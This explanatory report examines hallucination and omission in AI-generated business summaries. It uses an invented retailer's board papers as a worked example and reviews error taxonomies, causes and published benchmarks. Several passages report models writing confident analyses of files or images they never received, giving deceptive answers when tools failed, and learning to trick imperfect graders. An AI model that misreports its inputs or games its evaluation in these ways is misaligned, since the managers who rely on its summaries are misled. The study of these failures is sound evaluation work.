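# Reliability of AI-generated summaries and explanations in business decision support: hallucination, omission and grounding in source data

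## Errors a generated business summary can contain

A large language model (a "model" below) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Businesses use models to condense material that managers don't have time to read in full. The output may be a summary of a report or meeting, an answer to a question about figures in a database, commentary beside the charts on a dashboard, or a stated reason for a recommendation, such as raising a price or dropping a supplier. The person who acts on the text often has not seen the documents or figures behind it.

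In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA, which regulates US brokerage firms, lists "Summarization and Information Extraction" as its member firms' top use of generative AI. Some company directors also use AI this way. *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* (Lang, Lien and Timmermans, 2026) analysed survey responses from 777 people. Of those who used AI in their board work, about 40% used it to pre-read or summarise board papers and 24% to analyse financial reports. These figures probably overstate use among Norwegian directors, because the respondents volunteered and tended to be people already interested in AI. For the United States, *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) reports that most of the governance professionals surveyed did not know whether their directors used AI tools. The writer of a board paper therefore cannot be sure whether a director will read the paper itself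 or an AI summary of it.

Senior readers may also be less sceptical. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, describes a survey by the firm Charter of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of the managers and executives said they trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of other employees. These answers are self-reported, and people may behave differently when making a real decision.

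### A faulty summary

Thornby Tools is an invented retailer that sells tools to the public and to building firms. In November 2026 its board has to decide whether to lease a second warehouse, and the directors ask a model to summarise the quarterly papers. The papers contain these facts:

- Revenue was £48.2m in the third quarter, against £50.6m in the second, a fall of 4.7%.
- Gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods sold, rose from 30.9% to 31.4%.
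- One customer provides 22% of revenue, and its contract ends in January 2027.
- In a memo, the operations manager writes that a delayed shipment "may partly" explain the fall in revenue.

The papers are the source, meaning the documents, tables or query results on which an output is supposed to rest. A claim is one statement in the output that a reader can check by itself. The model produces four sentences:

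> Revenue fell 4.7% in the third quarter, to £48.2m. Gross margin was up 0.5%. A delayed shipment caused the fall in revenue. Price cuts by a rival also hurt sales.

Only the opening sentence is right.

"Gross margin was up 0.5%" contradicts the source, in which the margin rose by 0.5 percentage points, from 30.9% to 31.4%. A 0.5% rise would have brought it to about 31.05%. On revenue of £48.2m, the difference is roughly £170,000 of gross profit.

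The sentence about the shipment omits the manager's hedge. It presents the shipment as the certain and complete cause of the fall in revenue, although the memo supports it only as a possible and partial cause. This error is easy to miss because the shipment and the fall in revenue both appear in the papers. A director who believes the sentence will expect sales to recover once the goods arrive.

The rival is an addition, since no source document mentions one. The documents therefore support neither of the sentence's claims, that a rival cut its prices and that the cuts hurt Thornby's sales.

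The summary also leaves out the large customer whose contract ends within weeks of the board meeting, which is the most important information in the papers for directors about to commit to a warehouse. That customer accounts for 22% of third-quarter revenue, or about £10.6m, more than four times the £2.4m fall that takes up most of the summary.

A hallucination is a claim that the supplied source contradicts or does not support, even if the claim happens to be true. The margin, the shipment and the rival all fall under that definition. An omission is a fact in the source that the reader needs for the decision and that the output leaves out. Every summary drops most of its source, so an omission exists only relative to a decision. A branch manager ordering stock for next week could do without the customer's contract; the board cannot. Suppose the model had written this instead:

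> Revenue fell 4.7% in the third quarter, to £48.2m. Gross margin rose 0.5 percentage points, to 31.4%. The operations manager thinks a delayed shipment may partly explain the fall in revenue.

Every claim now has support, and the board is no better informed about the contract than before.

A summary can be supported by its source without repeating the source's wording. The papers give no figure for gross profit, but a 30.9% margin on revenue of £50.6m is £15.6m and a 31.4% margin on £48.2m is £15.1m, so the statement that gross profit fell by about £0.5m would be fully supported. It would also be useful to the board, because readers told only that "margin rose" tend to miss the fall in profit.

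Without the papers, Thornby's model would have had to answer closed-book, from what it learned in training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of this ability, with 2,104 factual questions that models must answer without external tools. The researchers confirmed that the answers are in Wikipedia, which developers can use as training material. Nobody has published Thornby's quarterly results, so a closed-book account of them could only be a guess. The alternative is grounding, which means supplying a source and requiring it to support every claim in the output. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by putting a document in the prompt and asking for a long answer based on it. The requirement matters as much as the document, since Thornby's model had the papers and still wrote about a rival.

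### Support from the source and truth about the world

Researchers use "hallucination" in two senses. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of summaries that experts checked by hand, distinguishes text that conflicts with knowledge of the world from text that does not adhere to its input. In its example, the source passage states that water has a smell. A summary that calls water odorless is true, but it is still a hallucination because it is unfaithful to the source. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) covers both senses by defining hallucination as fluent text that is either factually inaccurate or lacking external support. Anyone comparing two products on hallucination needs to find out which sense each vendor has measured.

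If a rival really did cut its prices in August, Thornby's summary would contain a true statement that the source papers do not support. Some readers would welcome it. Bao and colleagues label such additions "benign" if world knowledge, common sense or logic supports them and a reader would accept them. In their sample, which they restricted to cases where automatic checkers disagreed, 49% of the summaries by the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained a clearly unwanted hallucination. Including benign and questionable hallucinations raised the share to 84%.

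There is less reason to tolerate an unsupported claim in a board paper than in casual reading. A director will assume that the competitors' price cuts come from Thornby's own documents, when nobody at the company has established them. Even if the price cuts are real, that doesn't show that they hurt Thornby's sales, which is what matters for the decision. If competitors' prices matter to the board, someone can add a price survey to the source, and the model can then report them with support.

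Some cases remain arguable even when errors have been defined. Many finance directors would read "up 0.5%" as half a percentage point and see no error. Bao and colleagues' annotators also disagreed, though about half of them had published research on hallucination. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.748 for summaries that were either clean or plainly bad, and 0.58 when they also had to identify "questionable" ones. A company that wants consistent checking needs a written rule on percentages and percentage points, because experienced people will not all interpret them the same way.

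The opposite case, a claim that is faithful to the source but false, is more dangerous because it will pass a check against the source. Suppose a clerk at Thornby had entered one £2m order twice in the second quarter. Real revenue for that quarter would be £48.6m instead of £50.6m, and the real fall would be 0.8%. "Revenue fell 4.7%" would still match the papers, and the directors would spend their meeting on a decline that had mostly not happened. Grounding would not help, because it ties the text to the records without correcting them. The model cannot supply the right figure from its training either. If another document in the source gave the correct total, the model could at most flag the conflict and report both numbers, and whoever keeps the accounts would still have to correct the duplicate.

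### How researchers at a bank sort the errors

A reviewer marking up financial summaries needs finer categories than contradictions and additions. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) at the American bank BNY use ten categories to label summaries of financial texts. They define a hallucination as any claim that the source text contradicts or does not support. The examples below apply their categories to Thornby's papers.

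| Category | What goes wrong | A Thornby example |
|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | A fact attaches to the wrong person or organisation | "A supplier's contract ends in January 2027" (it is a customer's) |
| Numerical error | A number, percentage or date is incorrect | "Gross margin was up 0.5%" |
| Negation flip | A "not" disappears, or the meaning reverses | "Gross margin did not rise" |
| Temporal confusion | Events have the wrong date or order | "Revenue rose from £48.2m to £50.6m" |
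| Causal fabrication | The text invents a link between cause and effect | "Lower revenue pushed the margin up" |
| Unsupported inference | A conclusion goes beyond the source | "The higher margin shows that pricing is under control" |
| Detail fabrication | The text invents a specific detail | "The shipment arrived three weeks late" |
| Merging claims | Two separate statements become one false one | "The delayed shipment was for the customer that provides 22% of revenue" |
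| Omission of qualifiers | A tentative statement becomes definite | "A delayed shipment caused the fall in revenue" |
| Over-generalisation | A narrow statement becomes a broad one | "Revenue fell 4.7% this year" |

Pawar and colleagues built the list for a research dataset and do not present it as the bank's operating policy. They used a model to write fictional financial texts of about 500 words, most with features meant to provoke one particular error. For an entity swap, the text names at least three organisations or people of the same type and interleaves their figures. For a numerical error, it places similar figures close together, such as 3.2% and 3.7%. For a negation flip, it puts a phrase like "did not approve" in a subordinate clause. For a lost qualifier, it includes many phrases such as "subject to regulatory approval", which a summary might drop, turning "may acquire" into "will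 acquire". Quarterly accounts contain many of these features, and a company could use the same instructions to choose which of its own documents to check more closely.

The categories overlap. "Price cuts by a rival also hurt sales" contains both a fabricated detail and a fabricated cause, so a reviewer has to split it into two claims to label it properly. Even then, choosing the right category is harder than recognizing that a claim is wrong. In *Beyond Binary Detection*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026) sorted wrong answers about American company filings into nine categories and tested an automatic checker that could also see the correct answer. The checker correctly judged whether an answer was hallucinated in 95.6% of cases, but it chose the right category for only 56.1% of the hallucinations. For Thornby, this suggests relying more on a checker's judgment of whether an answer is hallucinated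 than on the category it assigns.

Other lists for finance use different categories. Chen and colleagues have a category for regulatory hallucinations, such as an invented legal requirement, which the BNY list would treat as a fabricated detail. *FRED* (2025) adapts a general list of six types by merging three vague ones (invented, subjective and unverifiable) and adding temporal and numerical errors, which are frequent in financial text. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a set of test questions on company filings, treats invented trends and invented comparisons as separate types of hallucination. It does not count excessive inference as hallucination, whereas Pawar and colleagues do count unsupported inference. The sentence about pricing being "under control" would therefore be a hallucination under the BNY scheme but not under *Fin-RATE*.

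None of the ten BNY categories covers a fact that a summary leaves out. "Omission of qualifiers" applies only to a claim that the summary includes without its original hedge. Pawar and colleagues give their automatic judge, a model that labels each summary, a list of every checkable fact in the source, which is most of what it would need to find missing facts. However, they tell it to check only the claims the summary makes, and a summary with no unsupported claims is rated "none" for severity. Thornby's corrected three-sentence version would get that rating even though it still omits the January contract.

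## Why a model misstates a source it has been given

Thornby's model received the quarterly papers and still wrote three sentences that the papers do not support. Several mechanisms can produce such sentences, and a reader can rarely tell from one bad sentence which mechanism caused it. The cause matters to whoever builds the system because each mechanism needs a different remedy. For example, rewording the request will not fix a PDF that failed to load.

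### Training knowledge competes with the source

A model receives the source and the request as one string of tokens, which are words or parts of words, with no separate channel for the source. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the likelier ones. Those probabilities depend on the string and also on the model's parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training until the model predicted its training text well. The words that follow "A delayed shipment", for example, depend on both the operations manager's memo and the business writing in which delayed shipments "caused" something. A rival's price cuts are a common explanation for falling sales, so Thornby's fourth sentence may have come from the training text, though the output alone cannot prove it.

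Researchers measure how strongly a model relies on its training by giving it a document that contradicts a public fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) used 450 questions like "Who directed this film?" and paired each with a sentence that gave a wrong answer. When that sentence came directly before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the document's answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4% of the time. When the models first answered from memory and then received the sentence, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models were less likely to accept a contradiction of a well-known fact. Llama 4 Maverick gave the document's answer for 84.6% of obscure subjects but only 53.8% of the most popular ones.

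The instruction mattered even more. The five models almost always followed the document when told to answer only from it, but when told to use their own knowledge, they followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. A prompt for board papers should therefore state that the papers are the authority.

A business would want the 99% behaviour, since its papers should override what the model learned elsewhere. But the test used a single blunt sentence, and real documents are messier. Jeripity Venkata recounts a 2021 experiment by Longpre and colleagues, who swapped a name in a passage but left the rest fitting the original. Models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages written to support the new answer, models followed them about 96% of the time. A board paper made by pasting new figures into last quarter's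 commentary has the same mismatch as the passages with swapped names. Subtle conflicts may also be worse than obvious ones. *MillStone* (2025) summarises a study in which plausible contradictions, close to what a model had learned, caused more confusion than explicit factual errors.

Prior knowledge still overrides supplied evidence in newer models. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, gave 28 models 1,116 questions about laboratory data, each answerable only from the evidence supplied. Prior knowledge overriding that evidence was the main cause of 22.2% of the errors by GPT-6 Astra, 20.8% of those by Claude Opus 5.5 and 22.9% of those by Gemini 4 Argon. In 118 of the 247 cases where search or code tools turned a right answer into a wrong one, the model gave too much weight to tool results, such as search hits, over the evidence in the question.

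Researchers have not settled how information from training and information from the prompt compete inside a model. Earlier work identified "memory heads" and "context heads", components that seemed to carry information from training and from the prompt, respectively. *Memory vs. Context* (2026) cites later findings that these components can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so disabling one of them does not reliably make a model follow its source.

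Thornby's revenue isn't in any model's training data, so a direct conflict between that data and the figure in the papers is unlikely. Conflicts are more likely over public facts. If the papers name a customer's new chief executive, the summary may name the old one, who appears in years of news coverage. A detail is suspect if it was true last year, or is true of most companies, but a search of the papers doesn't find it.

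### Position and length

To produce each token, a model weighs all the earlier tokens through a calculation called attention. In a longer text, that weight can be spread over more tokens. "Lost in the Middle" (Liu et al., 2023) showed that models answering questions from several documents made less use of information in the middle of the input than at either end. The models tested are long out of date.

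Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, ran a similar test on nine more recent models. They placed a school-level maths problem either in the middle or at the end of a long input, and varied the input's length and the surrounding text. The table gives the share of problems that four of the newer models solved.

| Model | 8,000 tokens, among unanswered problems: end / middle | 64,000 tokens, among worked solutions: end / middle |
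|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% / 44% | 100% / 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 100% / 64% | 96% / 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% / 68% | 100% / 96% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 98% / 78% | 94% / 96% |

Three of the four models handled 64,000 tokens (very roughly 48,000 words) of worked solutions, but all four had trouble with a much shorter input full of unanswered problems. Length alone is therefore a poor guide to risk. Length did severely affect an older model, MiMo-v2-Flash. With worked solutions, its score dropped by 12 percentage points from the end position to the middle at 8,000 tokens, and by 88 points at 64,000.

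These results call for caution because each percentage is based on only 50 problems, and none of the nine models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The researchers also moved the task itself, whereas Thornby is concerned about a fact somewhere in the papers. When the task was placed among other unanswered problems, some of the drop may have occurred because it was unclear which one to solve.

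The "lost in the middle" effect, in which models handle facts from the middle of a long document least accurately, appears in some tests but not others. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test on long documents, found the lowest accuracy in the middle for tasks about words and paragraphs. When the task was to fill in a missing sentence, most models did best in the middle, apparently because they could match surface cues in the neighbouring text. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which answers tended to get worse the later the evidence appeared. A model could therefore misstate a fact from any part of a board pack.

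One easy remedy is to repeat the request at the end. When the researchers repeated the maths problem there, all nine models came within four points of their normal score at 8,000 tokens. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four older models they retested still fell 10 and 12 points short. Thornby should put its request after the papers, or repeat it there.

A director might notice that a summary draws only on the opening and closing pages of a document and leaves out a middle page about the customer's contract. To check whether the page's position caused the omission, someone can move it to the front and run the request several times with the pages in each order. If the summary mentions the contract only when that page comes first, position is a likely cause.

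### Labels and numbers come apart

In a table, a figure gets its meaning from the row, the column and perhaps a note saying "£m". A summary has to put all of that into a sentence. Suppose Thornby's model writes:

> Thornby earned a gross margin of 31.4% on revenue of £50.6m. A customer worth £22m has a contract ending in January 2027.

The opening sentence combines the third-quarter margin with second-quarter revenue. This implies a gross profit of £15.9m instead of £15.1m, so profit would appear to have risen in the quarter when it fell. The other sentence gives 22% of revenue, about £10.6m, as £22m.

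Such slips can arise because the model writes by predicting the next word. After "revenue of £", both 48.2 and 50.6 are plausible continuations, because both follow the word "revenue" in the papers. Nothing in the procedure checks that the margin and the revenue belong to the same quarter. Once the model has written the wrong figure, it predicts the rest of the text from a passage that includes it.

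The best evidence in this area is indirect because it comes from maths problems. In the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested, 76% of the wrong answers to a problem in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% when the problem was at the end. The models often gave a correct number for the wrong question, which resembles taking revenue from the neighbouring column. However, the experiment did not measure how often models merge two quarters when summarising accounts.

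Searching for the figures will not expose this kind of mistake, because 31.4, 50.6 and 22 all appear in Thornby's papers. A reviewer has to check each number together with its entity, period and unit. It also helps to calculate the gross profit implied by the summary and check that it matches the gross profit implied by the accounts.

### A guess scores better than a blank

Many questions about a source cannot be answered from it. Thornby's memo, for example, gives one possible, partial reason for the fall in revenue, and a careful reply would add no others. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and testing push models towards fuller and less honest replies.

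Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Under their assumptions, a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at judging them. Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are the clearest case. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document it learned from was correct.

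Later training could teach a model to abstain, but the usual scoring works against it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, then:

- the expected score for answering is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*;
- the expected score for abstaining is 0.

If abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining, even when the guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

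They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If *p* is the probability that the answer is correct, the expected score for answering becomes *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is 60% sure has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points for answering, so it should abstain. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

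Results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show how scoring models only on accuracy can hide a large difference in how often they answer wrongly. On SimpleQA, a closed-book test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on most of the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would average −0.51 and the newer model −0.04.

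The calculation is sound, but it is harder to establish that scoring explains why today's models guess. Kalai and colleagues did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. The pretraining argument also has theoretical limits. *Innovation* (2026), which builds on an earlier version by Kalai and Vempala, points out that the earlier framework counts a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents from which the training data came. That definition is of little use for a private board paper, where a claim needs support from the document supplied. The incentive to guess carries over more readily, because scoring that gives nothing for abstaining also rewards a confident answer to a question the papers leave open.

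When a model guesses, its answers tend to be specific and to change between attempts. The model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts when asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew. Thornby can test for guessing by asking for something its papers do not contain, such as net profit, in several new sessions. A precise figure suggests that the model is guessing, even if the figure stays the same each time, and figures that vary confirm it.

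### Files that never arrive

A model can only work from the text that reaches it. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt), an essay written by the model Claude, describes how that text can go missing when a scanned PDF has no text layer, a length limit cuts off the file, or a link leads to a login page. The model may then receive little more than a request to summarise "Q3 board papers", and it can still produce a likely continuation. For Thornby, it might write "Revenue grew modestly while margins came under pressure", which would fit many retailers but is wrong about both Thornby's revenue and its margins.

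OpenAI tested a version of this problem by deleting the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. According to OpenAI's August 2025 announcement of GPT-5, its earlier model o3 gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The GPT-5 system card also describes a test in which web browsing tools failed, where the rate of deceptive answers was 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with missing inputs and broken tools, and rewarded it for reporting that it could not finish them. The lower rates fit the argument about incentives, although the two models also differ in other ways.

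The improvement did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 on prompts with strict and lenient requirements for the form of the answer. With strict requirements, such as "Only output an integer", the failure rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 to 88.8% for GPT-5.2. With lenient ones, it rose from 34.1% to 54%. OpenAI attributes this to GPT-5.2 putting the formatting instruction ahead of abstaining. GPT-5.2 did better in production traffic, where 1.6% of its answers were deceptive, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1.

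Other companies' models fail in the same way. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and other models about images without supplying them. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions common in model testing raised the rate to 90–100% for most of them.

More recent results vary widely between models. Han and colleagues removed the images from their laboratory questions and counted the responses that both noted the missing image and withheld an answer. GPT-6 Astra did this in 48.0% of responses, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.0% and Gemini 4 Argon in 0.8%, with an average of 9.2% across 28 models. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but about half of its responses in this test did not meet both criteria.

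Despite the low figures, the other answers were not all inventions. Gemini 4 Argon got 31.4% of the questions right without images, so the wording sometimes gave enough clues. A guess with a warning counted as an answer, and an empty response did not count as noticing the gap. The prompt also required a fixed format with a field for the final answer, much like OpenAI's strict condition. A company that makes its model fill in a template should include an option for "source missing".

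All these tests removed images, so their rates may not carry over to a text document that fails to load. Software should still count the characters extracted from each file and stop if there are too few or if the text ends early. A user without such a check can ask the model to quote a sentence from a particular page and compare it with the original.

Asking the model whether the missing file would have mattered is a weaker test. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked ten models that handle text and images how restoring a missing input would affect their answers, and then restored it. In 78 of 80 combinations of model and condition, the answers changed more often than the model had predicted. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap.

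### Whether more reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which can correct a misreading of the input. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it replied 2 or 3 each time. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. The model receives the word in chunks of several letters, and spelling it out got around this. Listing each figure with its quarter and unit before drafting a summary might likewise keep a model from merging some figures, but a letter count is weak evidence for that.

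Reasoning does not reliably protect against the other causes. The model o3 reasons before answering but still described missing charts in most cases. OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, can teach a model to be overconfident or to trick an imperfect grader. The much lower rate for gpt-5-thinking, also a reasoning model, suggests that what training rewards matters more than whether the model reasons. In the maths problems placed mid-text, GLM-5.1 scored 64% among unanswered problems with reasoning switched off, and MiMo-V2.5-Pro scored 44% with it switched on. These are different models, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning.

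Reasoning could also do harm. Jeripity Venkata found that models followed a document less often after committing to their own answer. A reasoning model that starts by recalling what it knows about a company might likewise become committed to that memory before it reads the documents it was given. This is conjecture, since the experiment put the model's answer in an earlier turn of the conversation and did not study reasoning steps. A proper test would change only the amount of reasoning and keep the model, documents and request the same.

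A reader also cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal that a source was missing. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the visual descriptions in models' reasoning when they had an image and when they did not.

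## Published failure rates with and without a source

Published hallucination rates for well-known models range from about 3% to 59%, partly because the models differ and partly because testers count different things. Suppose two firms offer Thornby a summarising tool, and the first quotes an error rate of 0.5% and the second 9.5%. The tools could be equally good if the first firm measured the share of claims that were wrong and the second measured the share of summaries with at least one wrong claim.

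### From wrong claims to wrong summaries

Let *p* be the probability that a claim is wrong and *n* the number of claims in a summary. If one wrong claim makes another neither more nor less likely, all *n* claims are right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a summary of 20 claims, each with a 0.5% chance of being wrong, that is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%.

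| Share of claims that are wrong | Chance of an error in 5 claims | In 20 claims | In 60 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 9.5% | 26.0% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 33.2% | 70.2% |

Errors in real summaries are not independent. A model that takes revenue from the wrong quarter in its opening sentence may go on to describe a trend that never happened. When errors cluster like this, the same number of wrong claims affects fewer summaries. If 100 summaries contain 20 claims each and 0.5% of the 2,000 claims are wrong, the ten wrong claims could fall in ten different summaries or all in one. The share of faulty summaries cannot exceed *n* × *p*, here 10%, so the 9.5% from the formula is close to the worst case.

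A failure rate per summary counts a summary with one misplaced decimal point the same as one that is mostly invented. It is still more useful than a rate per claim for a director who reads only the summary. A vendor who quotes a rate per claim should also say how many claims a typical output contains.

### Summaries of a supplied article

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, publicly ranks models by how often their summaries contain a hallucination. Each model receives an article and a prompt telling it to summarize the article using only the information provided, to infer nothing, and to stay under 20% of the original length. A program called a detector then judges whether the article supports the summary and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any score below 0.5 as a hallucination and publishes the share of summaries that score below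 it. A different cut-off would produce different rates for the same summaries.

In November 2025 Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones from finance, law, medicine, business and other fields. The new articles are up to 32,000 tokens long, very roughly 24,000 words. Vectara classes about half of them as high-complexity, such as a reference manual explaining which pins on a chip control how a device starts up.

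The lowest rate at the launch was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which can all reason before answering, exceeded 10%. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are better evidence of the size of the problem than of which product to buy.

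Vectara does not explain why strong reasoning models do worse than a cheap one. The rule against inference may be part of the reason, since even a correct calculation, such as the £0.5m fall in Thornby's gross profit, would break it. If reasoning models draw more conclusions of this sort, and if the detector marks them down, some of the summaries in the 13.6% were flagged for claims that a board would welcome. Someone would have to read a sample of the flagged summaries to check. Until then, a company that wants its model to calculate as well as summarise cannot assume that the cheap model is safer.

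Refusals can also lower a model's published rate. Vectara calculates the rate only from the articles a model summarised, and publishes the share it summarised as a separate "answer rate". Suppose two models each receive 100 articles. One summarises all of them and gets ten wrong, for a rate of 10%. The other declines the 20 hardest and gets four of the remaining 80 wrong, for a rate of 5%. The second model may still be no more accurate than the first on the articles that both summarised. Vectara limits this effect by including only models with an answer rate of at least 95% in its chart of the best 25.

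Failure rates also depend heavily on the difficulty of the texts. Vectara reports much higher rates on the new articles than on the old ones, and within the new set the rates rise with length and complexity. A vendor can therefore get a low rate by testing on short news stories. Thornby's quarterly papers, with their tables, footnotes and hedged memos, are more like the difficult half of the collection.

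Vectara has a commercial interest in high hallucination rates because it sells both the detector that judges the summaries and a tool that corrects hallucinations. It keeps the articles private, which stops developers from training on them but also stops outsiders from repeating the test. The judging is automated, and detectors give conflicting results on hard cases, as Bao and colleagues' collection of disputed summaries showed, so a gap of one percentage point between two models means little.

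The chance of encountering a hallucination rises when a reader depends on several summaries at once. If each summary in a 12-paper board pack has a 3.3% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.967¹², or 33%. If the rate is 13.6%, the chance is 83%. This again assumes independence, which is more reasonable between separate papers than within one.

### Long answers under a stricter rule

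Google researchers published the FACTS suite of four tests in December 2025. One test, FACTS Grounding, resembles Vectara's in that the model receives a document of up to 32,000 tokens and is told to use nothing else. Its human-written requests are more varied than Vectara's and call for long answers. They cover question answering, summarising and rewriting in fields including finance and retail.

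*The FACTS Leaderboard* uses two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, to score responses. Each judge evaluates the whole response and marks it accurate only if every claim is supported by the prompt or needs no support. The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. On 320 responses that people had also rated, the judges' verdicts matched the human ones 76% and 72% of the time.

The judges also check whether the response addresses the request, to stop models from scoring well by being vague. In one example, a user supplies a company's annual report and asks for the main reasons revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This reply contains no unsupported claims but is useless, so the judges disqualify it and it counts as inaccurate. Vectara's rate includes no such penalty.

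Two further verdicts in FACTS, coverage and no-contradiction, apply only to the test that uses images, though descriptions of FACTS sometimes apply them to the whole suite. For each question in that test, people wrote a list of essential facts. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 59.9%, but did both in 44.1%. The grounding test has no such list, so a summary of Thornby's papers that left out the January contract could pass it.

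The other two tests use short factual questions. For the closed-book test, the researchers kept only questions that five openly available models had all failed. In the search test, every model uses the same web search engine. In both tests, a Gemini model compares each answer with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The main score is the share marked correct. The closed-book grader can also return "unknown" when it cannot classify an answer.

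The table shows the results for four models. The "wrong" figures are 100% minus the right and declined shares, so in the closed-book column they may include a few answers that the grader could not classify.

| Model | Grounding: responses that passed | Search: right / wrong / declined | Closed-book: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 83.8% / 11.8% / 4.4% | 76.4% / 22.2% / 1.4% |
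| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.9% / 23.5% / 12.6% | 63.2% / 34.9% / 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 77.7% / 13.2% / 9.1% | 55.7% / 31.0% / 13.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 73.2% / 9.9% / 16.9% | 30.5% / 55.5% / 14.0% |

The grounding column is the most relevant to Thornby. Even the best of the 15 models in the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed on about a quarter of responses with the source document provided. Gemini 3 Pro failed on 31%, more than twice its rate on Vectara's articles. The two tests can both be right, because longer answers contain more claims that could fail and FACTS also counts evasive answers as failures.

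The gap can be wider still. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates under another judge, a model whose prompt includes examples of summaries with errors marked. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 6.65% and GPT-4.1 a rate of 11.94%. On FACTS Grounding, the same two models failed on 25.8% and 54.4% of responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-4.1 on both tests, but both models' failure rates were about four times as high on FACTS. The ranking of models can also differ between the tests. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the poster and worse on FACTS.

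Changing the judges alone can change a score. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version of the grounding test, the top model scored 83.6%. The second version has the same prompts and newer judges, and a year later its top score was 74.2%. The two versions use different scales, so joining their scores with a line on a chart would falsely suggest that models had become worse at reading documents.

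FACTS may also be biased, since Google built the suite and makes the Gemini models that took the top two places overall. Google DeepMind (2025) published 3,513 of the examples, and Kaggle, which Google owns, keeps the rest private and runs the tests. Models tend to favour their own outputs, so using GPT-5 as a second judge for grounding is a partial safeguard. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only judge for the closed-book test, although the researchers found the same ranking when they tried a panel that also included models from OpenAI and xAI.

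The people who wrote the grounding requests had instructions to avoid any that needed mathematical reasoning or expert knowledge. This limit matters particularly for financial work, because a score of 74% does not measure whether a model can calculate a change in gross profit or tell a percentage from a percentage point.

### Guessing when there is no source

In autumn 2026, much higher failure rates appeared for newer models. They come from a closed-book test by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models. In a closed-book test, models answer without a source document, so these rates don't measure the same thing as the lower ones.

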